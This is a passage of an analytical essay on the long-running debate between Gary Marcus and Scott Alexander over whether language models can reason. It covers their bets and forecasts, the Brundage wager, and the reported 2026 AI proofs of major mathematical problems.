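Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2. But he thought the wager had been "a stupid bet", because a company can train a model on any prompts that people have discussed in public. Alexander had opened his post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", and Marcus objected that five prompts can't show mastery. Within a few minutes he found others that GPT-4o failed. One was for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o got it wrong four times in a row, once by giving the bear two heads and the man both arms.

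Both men had found that GPT-4o failed on complicated pictures, but they disagreed about why. Marcus's prompt can't settle this because it is both long and full of unusual bodies. Asking for the three-headed bear by itself would have helped, but neither man reports trying it. If GPT-4o could draw the bear alone but not in a crowd, Alexander's explanation would look better, and if it still drew two heads, Marcus's would.

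### How reliable is "really"?

In The Gradient, Marcus wrote that if a system without syntax trees "really could converse and reason", it would vindicate Hinton and be a powerful indictment of linguistics. This is a better criterion than anything Alexander offered in 2019, because it specifies a possible result and whose view that result would support. But Marcus doesn't define "really". He complains in the same article that GPT-2 couldn't follow a simple sequence of events, stay consistent in nonfiction or give the same answer twice. These complaints show what he wanted, but he never says how often a program would have to get things right. He can't have meant always, since many of Surge AI's human workers would have failed his prompts.

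Marcus's reply to *My Bet* in June 2022 has the same gap. He wrote that language models on their own were weak at understanding the physical and psychological world, and added, "If that ever changes, I can retire." He also offered to bet Alexander that, if GPT-4 had basically the same architecture with more data, he and Davis could find lots of failures in its physical, temporal and causal reasoning with only a day's access. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

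He was right to decline, since the bet would have revealed very little. If a program fails a proportion p of prompts, the chance of finding at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a program fails 1 per cent of the time, two critics who make 300 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. A useful test would have fixed the prompts in advance and compared the program's failure rate with that of people.

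Marcus gave a much clearer answer a few days later, after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked him for tasks that even GPT-10 would do badly if nobody added new ideas. Marcus repeated an answer he had given to a similar question in May. He said he would post a YouTube video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was just like GPT-3 but bigger, with "no extra bells and whistles", could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh.

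That test is demanding and carries a public penalty, and most adults have the capacities it names. But the condition about bells and whistles has become nearly impossible to meet. It was natural in 2022, since GPT-3 was, as Marcus put it, pretty much a bigger GPT-2. Developers have since added post-training, long written reasoning and tools, and have little reason to build a GPT-10 without them. The condition was consistent with Marcus's argument, which was against scaling alone, but it means that a machine with these additions could pass the film test and he would not owe a video.

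### Odds on a paradigm shift

In the same week the two men exchanged probabilities. Alexander had made five forecasts, and Marcus replied to each.

| Forecast | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that Marcus admits is significantly better appears before 2030 | 97% | basically agrees |
| A language model that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning appears before 2030 | 66% | finds "deep-learning-based" too vague |
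| The first system most people accept as having general intelligence descends from the methods behind GPT-3 | 90% | finds "descendant" too loose |
| It does, and nobody had to add symbolic systems of the kind Marcus favors | 66% | 20% |
| It does, and it needed no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | 10% |

The last two lines show the disagreement most clearly. The penalty from the soup example, −ln(p), measures how much we would learn from either outcome. If general intelligence arrives without a paradigm shift, Alexander's penalty is 0.92 and Marcus's is 2.30. If it requires one, Alexander's is 0.51 and Marcus's is 0.11. The first outcome would count considerably against Marcus's forecast, while the second would count only a little against Alexander's, because he already thought a shift was more likely than not.

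The two could use these numbers to settle the dispute only if they agreed on what a paradigm shift is. Marcus said he would count a move from simply scaling to using a language model as one component of a larger system, for example one with a memory for symbolic statements. He would feel "particularly vindicated" if the shift involved traditional symbolic tools, though he accepted that he might be right about needing a shift and wrong about which one. Alexander said that the future system would differ from the models of 2022 by not much more than those differed from the models of 2015. This standard is very loose, because the Transformer dates from 2017, so a change as large as the one that made GPT-2 possible might not have counted as a paradigm shift.

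Marcus accepted the last two forecasts as bets, but neither man named a stake. Marcus also complained that Alexander had described him as saying GPT's failures "prove" his case, when he had only called them evidence. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*, Alexander changed the wording and listed their probabilities side by side. Alexander then stopped, noting that Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days and that this was probably a sign he should.

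### Films, novels and ten tasks

Marcus set his most specific tests in challenges to other people. In May 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that there would be no artificial general intelligence by 2029, and listed five things AI would still be unable to do: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if AI managed three. Other people joined in, and by 3 June *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) had raised the sum to $500,000. Musk did not reply to the original offer. Marcus later challenged Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, and *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* reports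 that an investor had offered to raise the stake to that amount. No such system had appeared by the end of 2025.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out the terms on 30 December 2024. If AI systems can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If they can't, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage would have to be about 91 per cent sure of winning to expect to break even. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

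The tasks include the films, the novels, the code and the proofs from the offer to Musk, but not the kitchen, because they left out anything physical. The others are:

- writing brief biographies and obituaries to the standard of The New York Times, without invented facts
- learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- writing persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases
- writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
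- writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar
- making paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize

The last three have to happen with little or no human involvement. A system that did the other seven tasks would still lose unless it also did one of these. A reader commented that this was closer to superintelligence than to general intelligence and that Marcus had got a good deal. Forecasters also seem to have noticed that the terms favoured Marcus. When 54 people had made predictions on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, they gave him an 83 per cent chance. The same page showed a 96 per cent chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030, which would have been enough for Musk to win.

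The bet has a year to run, and a panel of judges will decide it. The task about proofs looks much closer to being achieved than it did in 2024, though the two men made it more precise after the mathematician Daniel Litt complained. A program must now convert all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or can be traced back to them with limited reading.

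The film test is the oldest. In 2014 Marcus proposed a version that called for a program that could watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it. In July 2025 a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, evidently Marcus, wrote that "of course" nobody had solved it. Others replied that YouTube already had a button for asking Google's model about a video. One pointed out that answering questions about a famous series proves nothing, since the web is full of explanations of its characters' behavior, and that a fair test would need an unpublished script. Using unpublished material would also have improved most of the tests of Marcus's prompts.

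In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), Aaronson complained about critics who dismiss each new achievement and ask to be woken for the next one. That complaint applies more to Marcus's changing lists of prompts than to the film test, which he has kept for more than a decade.

### The proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used the company's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof is 17.4 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. Critics had used "stochastic parrots" since 2021 to suggest that language models only repeat what they have read. Aaronson meant the title ironically, but Alexander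 could have taken it almost literally, to mean that a pattern matcher had proved a great theorem. In July 2025 Alexander was still quoting the mathematician Terence Tao, who compared working with AI to advising a mediocre graduate student.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede describe the Riemann result as part of a rapid series of AI results. OpenAI released a proof for the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September, and hundreds of solutions to other long-open questions in October. The Navier-Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as among the hardest in mathematics.

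P versus NP, the problem Alexander chose, is another of the seven and is still open. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt in which AI agents post their work online and Lean checks every claim. After about 20 hours they had 457 checked lemmas, or minor results, and Maier saw no sign that the answer was any closer. Mathematicians have proved that three families of techniques cannot settle the question. Even a proof might not settle the argument between Alexander and Marcus, since Alexander had said in advance that it would reveal no new ingredient.

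The existing proofs support much of what he claimed. Systems that began as text predictors have now proved things that no human had managed to prove, even though people had said that a program that learns from patterns in text could never have the deep understanding that mathematics needs. These proofs did not require whatever the systems lack.

They are not a clean test of next-word prediction, however. In Alexander's story someone types in a theorem and a predictor writes out the proof. The real systems differ from that in several ways:

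- Post-training can reward a model for correct proofs, and not just for matching what people usually write.
- The models reason at length before they answer, so they can try an idea and abandon it.
- Many copies can work at once. The News International's *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts the cost of the 88-hour effort on the fluid-dynamics problem at millions of dollars.
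- A proof checker can reject every faulty step, so the model doesn't have to be reliable by itself.
- A mathematician may be choosing the direction.

A purer test would give a model with no post-training the statement of an unproved theorem and accept its first answer. The successes of 2026 don't show how such a model would do, and can't show how much prediction contributed to them.

The costs also matter for Marcus's bet with Brundage, because the two wanted each task to be feasible for roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The fluid-dynamics proof cost more than that, and Alpöge worked with Claude for months. Even if the judges treated mathematics as science, neither result would clearly qualify at 2026 prices.

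### Does a proof checker make it a hybrid?

Marcus responded within two days. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but explained why he did not consider it general intelligence. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, had guided the work throughout. The system also relied heavily on Lean, which Marcus describes as symbolic AI, and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Nothing comparable exists for medicine or business, he argued. He compared the achievement to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which amazed people but did not generalize to much else.

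He also repeated Alpöge's statement that the proof ran to 250,000 pages. The next day Alpöge admitted that he had been joking and that the true figure was about 60,000, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The organizations behind Lean and mathlib had already confirmed that the proof was correct.

The comparison with Deep Blue is only partly right. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be of little use to a hospital, but Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model that people also use for writing and programming. Alpöge's guidance is a good reason to doubt that Claude could have done this alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that it was reasoning, since a research student who needs a supervisor still reasons. In January 2020 Marcus asked whether a system without built-in trees could converse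 and reason, and he did not require it to work unsupervised. At least in mathematics, it now seems perverse to say that such a system can't reason. Marcus could fairly answer that Lean supplied the reliability he had always said was missing.

Marcus has been inclined to think that systems like this are the hybrids he wanted. In 2025 he argued that language models do better when they can run programs in Python, and that Python is a symbolic tool. He concluded that the companies had adopted his position without admitting it. By his 2022 definition, a language model working with Lean is probably a paradigm shift of the kind that would make him feel vindicated.

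Marcus has a good case with mathlib, which is the kind of large store of explicit, human-written knowledge he called for in February 2020. His case is weaker with Lean, because Lean checks proofs and rejects bad steps, but the language model has to think of the good ones. Marcus had wanted symbolic machinery inside the system to keep track of what was going on, such as where the keys were, and nobody built that into Claude. If any program that uses a calculator counts as a hybrid, the prediction that AI would need hybrids was too easy to satisfy. A fairer test would be to take away Lean and mathlib and see how much of the mathematics Claude could still do.

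The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede have raised the standard by arguing that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, a standard that 17.4 million lines of code don't meet. This is a reasonable complaint about how much mathematicians have learned from the proof, but it doesn't show that the program failed to reason, because an argument can be valid even if nobody can follow it.

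Marcus's general position has changed little. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists a February 2025 article whose headline includes the claim that pure scaling "has failed to produce AGI", and that July he predicted that simple counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The first claim is probably true, but it is much narrower than what he wrote about GPT-2 because it excludes nearly every system that people now use. The LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, by contrast, counts reasoning models as language models with extra training. The two sides can therefore agree on all the facts about a reasoning model and still disagree about whose prediction it confirms.

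Alexander's position has changed more. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from 2026, grants for the sake of argument that language models will never reach general intelligence and asks how long the missing idea would take. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted s years will probably last about as long again. The chance of waiting more than x further years is then

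s / (s + x)

The Transformer was nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. For something as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives an even chance within 16 years and a 25 per cent chance within about five. The rule is crude because it draws a forecast from a single interval, but it illustrates that "needs a new paradigm" doesn't have to mean "far away".

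Alexander's list of landmark discoveries includes the Transformer, training on human feedback, and reasoning in writing before answering. In 2022 he had given a 40 per cent chance that no further paradigm shift would be needed, and he doesn't say whether written reasoning would count as one. He now expects that if scaling ever stops working, the companies will spend a few confused months trying ideas they already have, and then progress will resume. A halt in the progress of language models, the one result that could have counted against his view in 2019, would therefore no longer change his forecast much.
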